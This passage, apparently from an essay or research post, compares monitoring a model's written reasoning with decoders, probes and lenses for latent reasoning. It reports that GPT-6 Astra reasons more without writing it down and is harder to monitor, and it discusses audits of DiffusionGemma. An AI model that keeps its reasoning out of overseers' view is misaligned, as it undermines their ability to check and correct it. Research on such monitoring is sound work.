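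Text can lose this advantage. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that GPT-6 Astra can do more without writing its reasoning down than earlier OpenAI models could, and that OpenAI is investigating alternatives such as monitoring activations. The post adds that no backup looks promising yet. As text becomes less informative, a fair comparison favours decoders more, even if the decoders don't improve.

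The choice also depends on what the developer wants to find out. For narrow questions where researchers can create labelled examples, a probe or a lens can already work almost as well as text, at least in small models. For discovering unknown problems, latent reasoning is at a disadvantage, because readers can't rely on a decoder's descriptions until someone has found a way to check them. Engels and colleagues want developers to run audits like theirs whenever they release a new latent model, because DiffusionGemma's results may depend on how Google trained it.
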